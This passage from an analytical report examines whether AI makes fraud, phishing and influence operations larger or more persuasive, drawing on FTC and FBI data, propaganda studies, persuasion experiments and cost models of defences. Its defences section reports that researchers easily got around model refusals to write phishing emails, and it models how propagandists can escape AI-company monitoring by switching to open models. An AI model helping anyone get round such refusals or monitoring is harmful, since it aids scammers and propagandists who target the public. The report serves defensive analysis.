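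Burns Koven interprets the larger number of transfers as a sign that AI helps scammers reach and manage more victims at once. This is plausible and fits with the compounds' tests of parallel conversations. The testimony also suggests that higher revenue means AI is making the larger scams more persuasive, but this doesn't follow, because in the published figures the higher daily revenue comes almost entirely from the larger number of transfers. AI may well have made the scams more persuasive, but the number of transfers doesn't distinguish that effect from scammers reaching or managing more victims. The Next Web goes further and describes "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them", although the figures come from different operations and measure neither reach nor conversion.

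Totals for all cryptocurrency scams differ from the comparison between groups, because they suggest that scammers received fewer but larger payments. Scammers received more than $12 billion in each of the past five years, and Chainalysis expects its total for 2025 to exceed $17 billion once it has identified more scams, a rise of roughly 40% at most. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the average payment rose by 253%, to about 3.5 times its earlier size. If both figures cover the same payments, the number of payments fell by more than half, and larger amounts account for all of the growth. Scammers may be finding richer victims or taking more from each, or Chainalysis may have become better at spotting scams that take large sums.

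### Counts of fake websites

Payment records leave out failed attempts, and industry counts of malicious activity usually don't show how many attempts succeeded. Burns Koven gives the example of Lighthouse, a Chinese-language seller of phishing kits. In 20 days, criminals used its software to create about 200,000 fake websites, which attracted well over a million potential victims in at least 121 countries.

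That is about five potential victims per site. But the figures don't show how many paid, or whether the sites were more convincing than older ones. They are also weak evidence of a scale effect from AI, because Lighthouse offers hundreds of templates that criminals can easily copy without a language model.

### Fraud reports to the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, collects fraud reports from the public and from other organisations. Its data allow a three-part split of reported losses:

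$$
\text{losses} = \text{reports} \times \text{share who lost money} \times \text{loss per victim}
$$

This resembles the formula for harm, but its first two factors are different. The first is the number of reports rather than attempts, and most people who receive a scam message never report it. The second is the share of people who lost money among those who reported, rather than among everyone a scammer approached.

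| Year | Reports | Share who lost money | Loss per victim | Loss per report | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.6 million | 27% | $14,200 | $3,800 | $10.0 billion |
| 2024 | 2.6 million | 38% | $12,700 | $4,800 | $12.5 billion |
| 2025 | 3.0 million | – | – | $5,300 | $15.9 billion |

(The losses per victim and per report are calculated from the published totals.)

Losses rose by 25% in 2024. The FTC (2025) noted that the number of reports stayed about the same, but a larger share of the people reporting had lost money. The average loss per victim fell by about 11%. On a log scale, the change in the share who lost money accounts for 153% of the increase in losses, the change in loss per victim for −53%, and the number of reports for none of it. If the number of reports tracked the number of attempts, these figures would imply that scams had become much more convincing but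 no more common.

That conclusion may be right, but a change in who reports scams would produce the same numbers. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of people who reported a loss rose by about 286,000, and the number who reported a scam without a loss fell by about as many. More convincing scams would have this effect, because more of the people targeted would lose money. But more victims may also have come forward, while fewer people reported messages they recognized as scams. Consumer watchdogs have noticed a greater willingness to report losses, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

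The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress, gives 3 million reports and $15.9 billion in losses for 2025. The number of reports rose by about 15% and the average loss per report by about 10%, so the increase in reports accounts for roughly 59% of the growth in losses, compared with none of the growth in 2024.

Part of the rise in reports has an administrative explanation. The FTC added 70 data sources to its database during 2025, including toll authorities, according to its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). In the same year, reports about scammers who pose as government agencies rose by 40%, which the FTC attributes partly to fake texts about unpaid tolls. The texts were a real wave of fraud, and Lighthouse's customers sent many of them. But the new contributors may also have passed on complaints that would not have been counted a year earlier.

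Small changes in reporting habits have large effects on the statistics because so few victims report fraud. The FTC's statement cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If that share rose to 6%, the number of victims in the statistics would grow by 25% without any additional fraud. If the average loss stayed the same, this would be enough to explain the whole rise in reported losses in 2024.

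A small number of very large losses also strongly affects the totals. The FTC attributes the growth since 2020 largely to a sharp increase in the number of people who report losing $100,000 or more. Losses are uneven in imposter scams, in which the scammer poses as a bank, a business or an official. The FTC received over a million reports of these scams in 2025, and the reported losses totaled $3.5 billion. Quartz (2026) reports that about four in five of these people lost nothing and that the median loss was $700. These figures imply that about 200,000 victims lost an average of $17,500 each, 25 times the median. The average loss can therefore rise even when most victims lose no more than before.

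Some of the growth has causes older than today's AI. Reported losses rose by almost half, from a little over $6 billion in 2021 to nearly $9 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. Losses have not grown as fast in any year since. Scammers have also changed how they reach people. Losses to scams that began on social media were eight times higher in 2025 than in 2020, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). Social media gives scammers free access to strangers and a good deal of information about them, which could raise both the number of attempts and the success rate even without AI.

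### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center publishes a second set of statistics, which is not independent of the FTC's because the centre's complaints also go into the FTC's database. Complaints to the FBI rose from 859,532 in 2024 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, 2026) to 1,008,597 in 2025. Losses rose by 26% to $20.9 billion (FBI, *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). The increase in complaints accounts for about 70% of the growth in losses, and the increase in average loss per complaint accounts for the rest.

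The FBI's report also breaks the figures down by type of crime. The ratios below compare 2025 with 2023.

| Type of crime | Complaints | Loss per complaint | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | × 1.84 | × 1.03 | × 1.89 |
| Tech support scams | × 1.27 | × 1.81 | × 2.31 |
| Posing as the government | × 2.28 | × 0.89 | × 2.02 |
| Romance scams | × 1.30 | × 1.10 | × 1.42 |
| Business email compromise | × 1.15 | × 0.90 | × 1.03 |
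| Phishing and spoofing | × 0.64 | × 18.0 | × 11.5 |

Losses from investment fraud, the costliest type, grew almost entirely because there were more complaints. Losses from tech support scams, in which a caller pretends to fix the victim's computer, grew mainly because the average loss per complaint rose. If AI had one dominant effect on fraud, losses would probably have grown in more similar ways across types of crime.

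In business email compromise, a fraudster emails a company posing as its boss or supplier and asks for a payment. Losses from this fraud grew by only 3% in two years, and the average loss fell, so the complaints show no sign of a large uplift from AI. This is useful evidence because the fraud depends on convincing emails, which one would expect AI to help write. Perhaps these fraudsters already wrote well enough, or better defences by companies and banks cancelled out the gain from AI.

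The phishing figures are weaker evidence of better attacks than they appear, because the recorded ages of the people complaining also changed sharply. Between 2023 and 2025, complaints fell by 36%, while the average loss per complaint rose from $63 to $1,127. Over the same period, complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064, or from 1% to 25% of the total, while complaints from everyone else fell by about half. Criminals are unlikely to have changed their targets so abruptly. More likely, the FBI changed how it recorded complaints, or a different group of people began to file them.

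### Complaints that mention AI

For 2025, the FBI counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That was 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The average loss was about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

Most of this gap comes from the mix of crimes. Investment fraud, where losses are very large, makes up 19% of the AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Without investment fraud, the average loss is about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints. Within individual types of crime, the differences go both ways:

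| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Romance scams | 626 | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Tech support scams | 574 | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,100 | $123,000 |

The label also depends on whether the victim noticed the AI. A message that a scammer polished with ChatGPT is harder to recognise afterwards than a fake video of a celebrity. The FBI says that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, and the interviews from the scam compounds suggest that the true share is far above 2%. The label is most likely to be missing from complaints in which the AI was convincing enough to go unnoticed, and those are the complaints that would show a quality effect.

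## Does AI make influence operations larger or more persuasive?

Influence operations leave few complaints or payment records, because people rarely know when covert propaganda has persuaded them. To estimate an operation's effect, researchers need to know how much it publishes, how many people see it and how far it changes their minds:

$$
\text{total change of opinion} = \text{items produced} \times \text{reach per item} \times \text{change per exposure}
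$$

The scale effect changes how many items, such as articles or posts, an operation produces, and the quality effect changes how much each exposure shifts opinion. Reach per item, the number of real people who see each one, is best treated as a separate factor, because the same article will persuade more people on a popular site than on an obscure one.

### A Russian site before and after AI

In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that DC Weekly, which looked like an American news site, had fictional journalists and belonged to a Russian influence operation. The site helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one about President Zelenskyy buying luxury yachts. Most of the site's other articles were ordinary news from other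 outlets, probably to make it look genuine.

Until September 2023, the operators copied these articles almost word for word, largely from the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, mainly from Fox News and Russian state media. The date is known because some of the published articles contained stray notes from the model.

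Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used this switch in *Generative propaganda* to compare the site before and after it adopted AI. Their study is the closest thing to a test of both effects in a real campaign. They had downloaded nearly everything on the site before its exposure, and they analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The operators had published much less in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase.

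They also concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics. A statistical model divided each article's content among 28 topics, and they calculated the entropy of the result:

$$
H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i
$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic *i*. Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and higher for one that mixes several. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45 after the switch, and it also rose in analyses with other numbers of topics, from 4 to 48.

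However, this measures the variety within each article, not across the site. A site that published one article on each of 28 topics would have an average entropy of zero. The site also began to draw on mainstream outlets, whose stories lacked the slant the operators wanted until AI rewrote them, and this is better evidence of breadth. The subjects changed too. A second model scored each article from 0 to 1 for whether it mentioned guns, and the average rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October. The average score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after Wack and colleagues adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, so the war that began in Israel that October doesn't explain them.

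A survey of 880 American adults tested the persuasiveness of ten randomly chosen articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Articles from both periods made readers considerably more likely to agree with the main claim. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

Wack and colleagues had no audience data, so any estimate of the change in the site's total influence depends on an assumption about readership. If the average article had as many readers as before, total influence rose about 2.4-fold, and nearly all of the rise would count as scale in a log split. If nobody read the extra articles, total influence didn't rise at all.

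The baseline is also unusual because writers at established outlets wrote the copied articles, which are harder to match than the work of a poorly paid propagandist. The site also changed its sources on the same day it began rewriting articles with AI, so the survey can't separate the effect of AI rewriting from the effect of starting with different articles. Twenty articles from one site are a small sample, even with 880 readers.

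It isn't clear what caused the rise in output. Copying an article costs almost nothing, so AI can hardly have made each one cheaper to produce. It may have helped by making more sources usable and by choosing stories, since the stray notes show that the operators also had a model score articles for importance. Or the operators may have expanded the site for other reasons, which Wack and colleagues can't rule out.

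We can also learn little from the article count about the invented stories that gave the operation its largest known audience. More background news may have made those stories more believable, but neither the count nor the survey would show that.

### Propaganda articles by older and newer models

An earlier survey found that AI-written articles could be roughly as persuasive as real propaganda. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues showed 8,221 Americans in December 2021 articles from covert Russian or Iranian campaigns, or GPT-3 articles on the same six topics. They asked whether respondents agreed with the original article's main claim, such as that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians.

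| What respondents read | Agreed with the claim | Gain over no article | Gain relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% | – | – |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points | 1 |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% | 19.1 points | 0.83 |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% | 21.2 points | 0.92 |
| GPT-3, with better instructions | 46.4% | 22.0 points | 0.96 |
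| GPT-3, with better instructions, best of three | 52.7% | 28.3 points | 1.23 |

(The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.)

A little human help removed most of the gap between GPT-3 and the original propaganda. The last row is weaker evidence that AI was better, because Goldstein and colleagues used the survey results to pick the best article on each topic, while a propagandist would have to guess which article would work. The highest of three noisy scores is also usually partly luck, and the original propaganda had only one version per topic, so it couldn't benefit in the same way.

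GPT-3 is now very old, but newer models may not make a single written message much more persuasive. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 720 messages from 24 models and found that each increase in model size brought a smaller gain in persuasiveness. A stronger model has little room to do better in a short article, but much more in a conversation.

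### Conversations with experts and with AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models with several groups of people. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers, most of whom had held thousands of such conversations. They could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

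| Human persuaders | Change of opinion, human | AI's lead | AI relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points | 2.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points | 1.8 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points | 1.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points | 1.4 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points | 1.9 |

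(Changes are relative to a chat about a non-political topic. The last column is calculated from the other two.)

In conversations, AI has a clear quality effect even against skilled humans. Neither the DC Weekly survey nor the GPT-3 survey found this for articles. The studies cover nearly 19,000 conversations in total, so chance is not a plausible explanation. No individual human persuader in the first two studies did better than the AI average once the researchers allowed for luck.

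The AI's advantage seems to come from its writing speed. It replied almost at once with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Each conversation counts as one attempt, so this is a quality effect, but it comes from the same fast writing that produces a scale effect elsewhere.

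Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up. Personal details mattered less than they did in phishing. The Decoder reports that in earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each extra factual statement added about 0.3 points on average, while three ways of personalising the conversation each had an effect of less than one point.

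AI can also get people to act. In another study, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence, about three times as much.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The article surveys measured only opinions, so they may be a poor guide to whether propaganda makes people vote, protest or donate.

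Most of the change in opinion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the debater and canvasser studies again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. An operation that relied on such conversations would have to hold them shortly before a vote, or repeat them.

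AI could also make far more of these conversations possible. At a median of 14 minutes each, a staff of 400 working eight hours a day could hold at most about 13,700 a day, while an AI can talk to many people at once. But the participants were paid to chat. An influence operation would have to find strangers willing to spend 14 minutes discussing policy, and the experiments don't show how many would agree to.

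### What AI saves a propagandist

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how much AI could cut the cost of writing social media posts. News reports about Russian propaganda firms suggest that writers earn $1.41 to $9.53 and produce 5 to 25 posts per hour. Musser's average for a human-written post is 44 cents, while a post from a language model cost between 0.06 and 2.4 cents.

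Musser expected most operations to have a person check each AI post before publishing it. This is cheaper than writing by hand when

$$
\frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L} + c\right) < \frac{w}{L}
$$

Here *w* is the hourly wage, *L* is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *α* is how many times faster checking is than writing, *c* is the cost of running the model for one post, and *p* is the share of the model's posts that are usable. Because *c* is small, the condition is roughly *α* > 1/*p*. If only one post in four is usable, a person must be able to check posts more than four times as fast as they can write them.

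Suppose checking a post is five times as fast as writing one and the model costs one cent per post. Each checked post then costs 9.8 cents. If half are usable, a usable post costs 19.6 cents, which is 55% less than the 44 cents a human-written post costs. If three quarters are usable, it costs about 13 cents, a saving of 70%. If only a fifth are usable, it costs 49 cents, and hiring a writer would be cheaper.

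Nobody knew how fast propagandists could check posts, so Musser drew values of *α* between 2 and 10, a range that roughly matches results from studies of programmers. On average across 10,000 draws of the uncertain values, AI broke even when about 25% of its posts were usable. When 75% were usable, it cut the cost of content by more than two thirds, saving over $3 million for a campaign of ten million posts. Musser puts the largest likely saving at about 70%.

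A propagandist who spent the whole 70% saving on more posts could publish about 3.3 times as many, somewhat more than the increase at DC Weekly. But Musser notes that maintaining fake accounts often costs more than writing for them. If content made up a fifth of the budget and the other costs grew in proportion to output, the same saving would pay for only about 16% more posts.

Current models produce unusable text much less often than 2023 models did, so an operator may decide not to check posts. Even at the top of Musser's range, an unchecked post costs 2.4 cents, about an eighteenth of the cost of a human-written one. Writing then hardly limits output, but working accounts and people who read their posts remain scarce.

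The model also leaves out a possible gain in reach. Human propagandists often save time by posting the same text repeatedly, which helps investigators identify their accounts. AI can word every post differently, so the accounts may last longer and reach more people.

### The argument from scarce attention

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, argue that fears about AI's effect on the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation are overblown. People already have far more to read than they have time for, so extra misinformation may go unread. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the argument, *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, better writing may not help either, since polish can make content look less authentic, and personalised messages do little because most recipients don't pay attention to them.

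When attention is scarce, the formula's reach per item falls as the number of items rises. If DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles for the same total readership, the average audience per article fell to about 42% of its former size and the scale effect was zero.

Even if total attention is fixed, an influence operation can gain a larger share of it by increasing its output faster than other publishers. Suppose it produces 1,000 of the million items competing for an audience. If it raises its output to 2,400 while the others' output stays the same, its share of items rises from 0.1% to about 0.24%. Its share of attention would rise equally if people picked items at random, but they mostly see items from sources they follow or that a platform recommends. An operator without an audience may therefore gain nothing from publishing more.

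*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. If a typical article has 500 readers and persuades 10% of them, it changes 50 minds. Doubling its persuasiveness changes 50 more, while giving it a hundred times as many readers changes 4,950 more. The 1.4-fold to 2.7-fold advantages that AI had over humans in conversation are small compared with these differences in reach.

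The experiments since 2023 weaken one part of the sceptical case. A 13-point change of opinion or a 20-point rise in petition signing is a large effect for a short chat, so it is no longer plausible that better persuasion makes little difference to people who are paying attention. But Hackenburg and colleagues suggest in the petition study that the main obstacle may be getting people to engage, because all eight persuasion strategies they compared worked fairly well.

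People might also turn away from AI if they recognised it, though a covert operation would conceal its use. The evidence for this reaction is mixed. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to judge descriptions of political campaigns. People found contact from an AI less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy than contact from a person, and said it would damage their trust in the organisation behind it. Of the six outcomes measured, only willingness to take part was not consistently worse for AI. But labels don't seem to make messages less persuasive. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages were equally persuasive whether the label named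 an AI or a human expert as the author.

Repetition may be a better reason to worry about quantity. People tend to find a statement more credible after seeing it several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* raises the possibility that propagandists could use AI to strengthen campaigns that rely on repeating a message across many accounts. The posts would still have to reach people, but ten posts seen by one person might have more effect than ten posts seen by ten different people, so the effect of each exposure would depend partly on the number of posts.

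*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) takes a similar view to Simon, Altay and Mercier but makes an exception for groups with few resources, because AI could help them produce content they couldn't otherwise afford. The number of operations could therefore grow even if established ones gained little.

### How many people real operations reach

Russia's Internet Research Agency ran the best-known influence operation before language models, during the 2016 US election. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that the agency employed a team of 400 people to produce almost 1,000 items a week at its peak. The items appeared on 470 pages, accounts and groups, and reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook alone. Researchers still disagree about whether the operation had much effect.

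Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several produced a lot of content or used many accounts but showed little sign of reaching a real audience. The report grades them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six (the widest impact).

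| Operation | Output or accounts | Main channels | Evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | About 70 fake news sites and more than 300 X accounts | Little engagement; Category Two |
| Turkish firm targeting Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts | X and a fake news site | No evidence of spread to real communities; Category Two |
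| Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic | Daily radio content | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Category Four |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | Existing state outlets | From about 2,000 views of a Telegram post to a live broadcast |

A single account at Anthropic produced the French agency's articles, which amount to about nine weeks of the Internet Research Agency's peak output. AI had made the articles easier to produce, but most of them drew almost no response. In the Malaysian case, the operators' own dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one politician's account. These figures are poor evidence of reach because Anthropic couldn't verify them and the operators had requested a million artificial views for the prime minister.

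Anthropic found that influence operations reached the widest real audiences when state media distributed their material. AI let individual employees of these outlets produce far more than they could have without it. Because the outlets already had listeners and viewers, this extra output could increase their influence, though Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the outlets' total output involved its models.

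OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) similarly concludes that AI-generated content probably did not drive engagement, and that the popularity of the accounts that posted it mattered more. Some operators seem to have reached the same conclusion. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network that used ChatGPT to automate its work across several platforms, but also used fake personas to encourage an influencer who was already criticising the US. Winning over an influencer gives a campaign access to an existing audience.

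Operators can also reach a person's contacts by impersonating that person. In one of Anthropic's cases, they cloned a real activist's account and held live conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran. They probably reached few people, but those people thought they knew the sender and so had a reason to reply that strangers contacted by an unknown account would lack. The results on AI conversation are most worrying in this setting, although the experiments didn't test impersonation.

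These cases fit the argument from scarce attention, but they are not a fair sample. Anthropic often sees operations while their operators are still preparing them, and it banned several before they could build an audience, which partly explains their low reach. The comparison with 2016 is also uneven, because platforms have put more effort into removing fake accounts since then. Operators who run an open model on their own computers don't appear in an AI company's records, however many people they reach.

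## Which defences act on each effect?

A defence can reduce the number of attempts, the success rate or the harm per success. Halving any one of them halves the total harm, even if AI increased a different one. If AI triples the number of phishing emails, a filter that stops half of them still halves the losses. But AI can change how well a defence works. A filter that looks for clumsy writing catches few phishing emails once they are well written, and a limit on messages per sender hardly affects an attacker who now needs fewer messages.

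### Limits on bulk email

Since February 2024, Google has required bulk senders to authenticate their email, which shows that a message comes from the domain in the sender's address. A bulk sender is anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, and a sender who reaches that threshold once is classed as a bulk sender permanently. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, bulk senders should also keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%, or 15 reports per 5,000 messages. Higher rates make it harder to reach the inbox. Gmail began enforcing the rules more strictly in November 2025.

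*New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that, before the bulk-sender rules, a requirement for some form of authentication cut the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received by 75%. After the bulk-sender rules, the number fell by 65%, or 265 billion messages in 2024, according to tech360.tv.

These figures don't show how much phishing fell, because a fraudster can register a domain and correctly authenticate emails sent from it. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) found that 10.4% of phishing emails passed DMARC, a standard authentication check, while fewer than half of legitimate emails did. The data end in 2021, before Google's rules. A failed check is probably better evidence of fraud now that more legitimate senders authenticate, but a pass still shows only that the sender controls the domain.

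The bulk-sender rules do little against spear phishing. Someone who writes to the 300 employees of one company stays far below the 5,000-message threshold, and the rules don't cover mail sent to work accounts that Google hosts for organisations.

Better writing can also allow more attempts by helping a sender stay under the 0.3% limit on spam reports. If one recipient in 200 (0.5%) reports a crude email, the sender is over the limit. If AI makes the email more convincing and only one in 500 (0.2%) reports it, the sender can keep sending.

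Attackers can spread their emails over many domains, but they have to pay for each domain. Heiding and colleagues estimate that replacing domains once spam filters recognise them costs about one cent per email. Stricter limits on registering domains would raise this cost and hurt bulk phishers most, because they earn the least per email.

Taking down a phishing site makes every email that links to it useless, including those already sent, but it has to happen quickly. Oest and colleagues found that only 38% of victims' visits came after the site had been detected, so even an instant takedown at that point could not have prevented the rest.

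### Monitoring and refusals by AI companies

AI companies can monitor how customers use their models and ban those who produce phishing emails or propaganda. Musser estimated how much this would cost a propagandist who has to open a new account after every ban. Musser assumed that each ban takes up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, worth $6.84 on average.

If fewer than one output in 1,000 leads to a ban, bans hardly affect the propagandist's costs. If one in ten does, AI becomes more expensive than human writers. Musser estimates that monitoring could raise the cost of a ten-million-post campaign by a maximum of just under $1 million to about $3.5 million, depending on how much of the model's output is usable.

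Those estimates assume that the only alternative is to pay human writers. But a propagandist can also run an open model, which nobody monitors, on their own computers. The monitored model is then the cheaper choice only as long as

$$
P\lambda < \left(\frac{w}{\alpha L} + c\right)\frac{p_1 - p_2}{p_2}
$$

*P* is the cost of a ban and *λ* is the chance that an output leads to one. The term in brackets is the cost of generating and checking one post, as in Musser's cost model above. *p*₁ is the share of the monitored model's posts that are usable, and *p*₂ is the same share for the open model.

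If generating and checking a post costs 9.8 cents, as in the earlier example, and the open model produces 90% as many usable posts as the monitored one, the right-hand side is about 1.1 cents. At $6.84 per ban, the propagandist switches to the open model once more than about one output in 630 leads to a ban. After that, further improvements in detection don't add to the propagandist's costs.

If an open model is 90% as good as the monitored one, Musser estimates that monitoring can cost a propagandist at most just under $250,000 for ten million posts, or 2.5 cents each. If the open model is equally good, monitoring costs the propagandist nothing. Making new accounts harder to open, for example by requiring proof that the customer is a real person, would raise *P*, but the same limit on the propagandist's costs would apply.

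Musser's model may understate the value of a ban, because it assumes that the operation simply resumes under a new AI account. If the AI company's investigation also helps social media platforms find and remove the operation's fake accounts, the propagandist has to replace them, which often costs more than the writing.

Monitoring can also lower the quality of attacks. Czybik and colleagues assume an attacker who avoids commercial services for secrecy and uses open models instead. Those models profiled recipients less well than ChatGPT, so an attacker who switches to avoid detection may send just as many emails but get fewer clicks.

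Refusals could have a similar effect, but they gave little protection in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues. Most models refused explicit requests for phishing emails, but the researchers easily got around these refusals, and no model refused to gather information about the recipients. Models that refused more often would also refuse to write many legitimate emails, because a good phishing email may differ from a genuine invitation only in the sender's intent.

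### Spam filters and AI detectors

Filters reduce the success rate rather than the number of attempts, because a blocked email is still an attempt. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, adds that a new language model blocks 20% more spam than before, and that users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier.

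These are a company's figures about its own product, and they are weak evidence about spear phishing. Nearly all phishing is generic, so a filter could miss every personalised email and still block 99.9% of all phishing. The number of reports would also fall if the remaining scams were harder to recognise.

At Braunschweig, the university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 test emails. Czybik and colleagues attribute this to how closely the emails resembled normal correspondence, whether a person or a model had written them. They note that the filter could have caught the campaign by its sender names, which recurred across many emails. Detecting repeated features works better against large campaigns, because a pattern becomes visible only after many messages.

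Language models can also detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues asked two models to rate how suspicious each of 381 emails was, and counted a rating above 50% as a detection.

| Type of email | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, from the experiment | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| AI-written, to invented people | 250 | 100% | 18% |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
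| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| All phishing | 363 | 97% | 26% |
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |

(The GPT-4o figures for invented people and for all phishing are calculated from the other published percentages.)

Claude's result is impressive, but 18 legitimate emails are far too few to measure its false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of legitimate emails would have a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18. Someone who gets 50 legitimate emails a day would have about five wrongly flagged every day, and would probably turn the detector off.

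The 97% may not carry over to other attacks either. The AI-written emails all came from the same tool, so they were probably very similar. Claude often cited the sender's address as suspicious, but that clue is missing when an attacker writes from a colleague's hijacked account, as in the trial by Bethany and colleagues. GPT-4o did much worse than Claude, so detection also depends heavily on the choice of model.

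Cost is less of an obstacle. Screening 1,000 emails cost between $3 and $9, and Heiding and colleagues estimate that most language models would already prevent more losses than they cost to run.

### Training people to recognise phishing

Many organisations send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this training on more than 19,500 employees of a hospital system in San Diego. They randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group that saw only an error page, and sent them simulated phishing emails over eight months.

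Trained employees were 9.5% less likely to click, a difference of 1.7 percentage points on average. Click rates varied far more with the choice of email, ranging in the control group from 1.6% for an email about an Outlook password to 31.0% for one about holiday policy.

A 9.5% cut in clicks from training is too small to cancel the quality effect measured at Braunschweig, where personalisation raised clicks about 1.8-fold. Training would have to cut clicks by 44% to offset that increase. With a 9.5% cut, personalised emails would still get about 1.6 times as many clicks as generic ones did before training.

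The result was weak partly because few people read the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later than those who were shown one but didn't complete it. They may have been more careful to begin with, though completing a static lesson had no such benefit. The annual security course required of all employees made no measurable difference.

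Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found that training had no significant effect on clicks or reports among 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. But the untrained group had only 462 people. With a click rate of around 10%, chance could move that group's result by almost three points in either direction, so the trial could easily have missed an improvement as small as the one in San Diego.

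The same trial gives better evidence on email quality. Security staff rated each email's difficulty by its visible mistakes and by how well it fitted the company's normal correspondence. The click rate was 7.0% for easy emails and 15.0% for hard ones. AI can help attackers avoid mistakes and match the company's correspondence, so it could plausibly turn many easy emails into hard ones.

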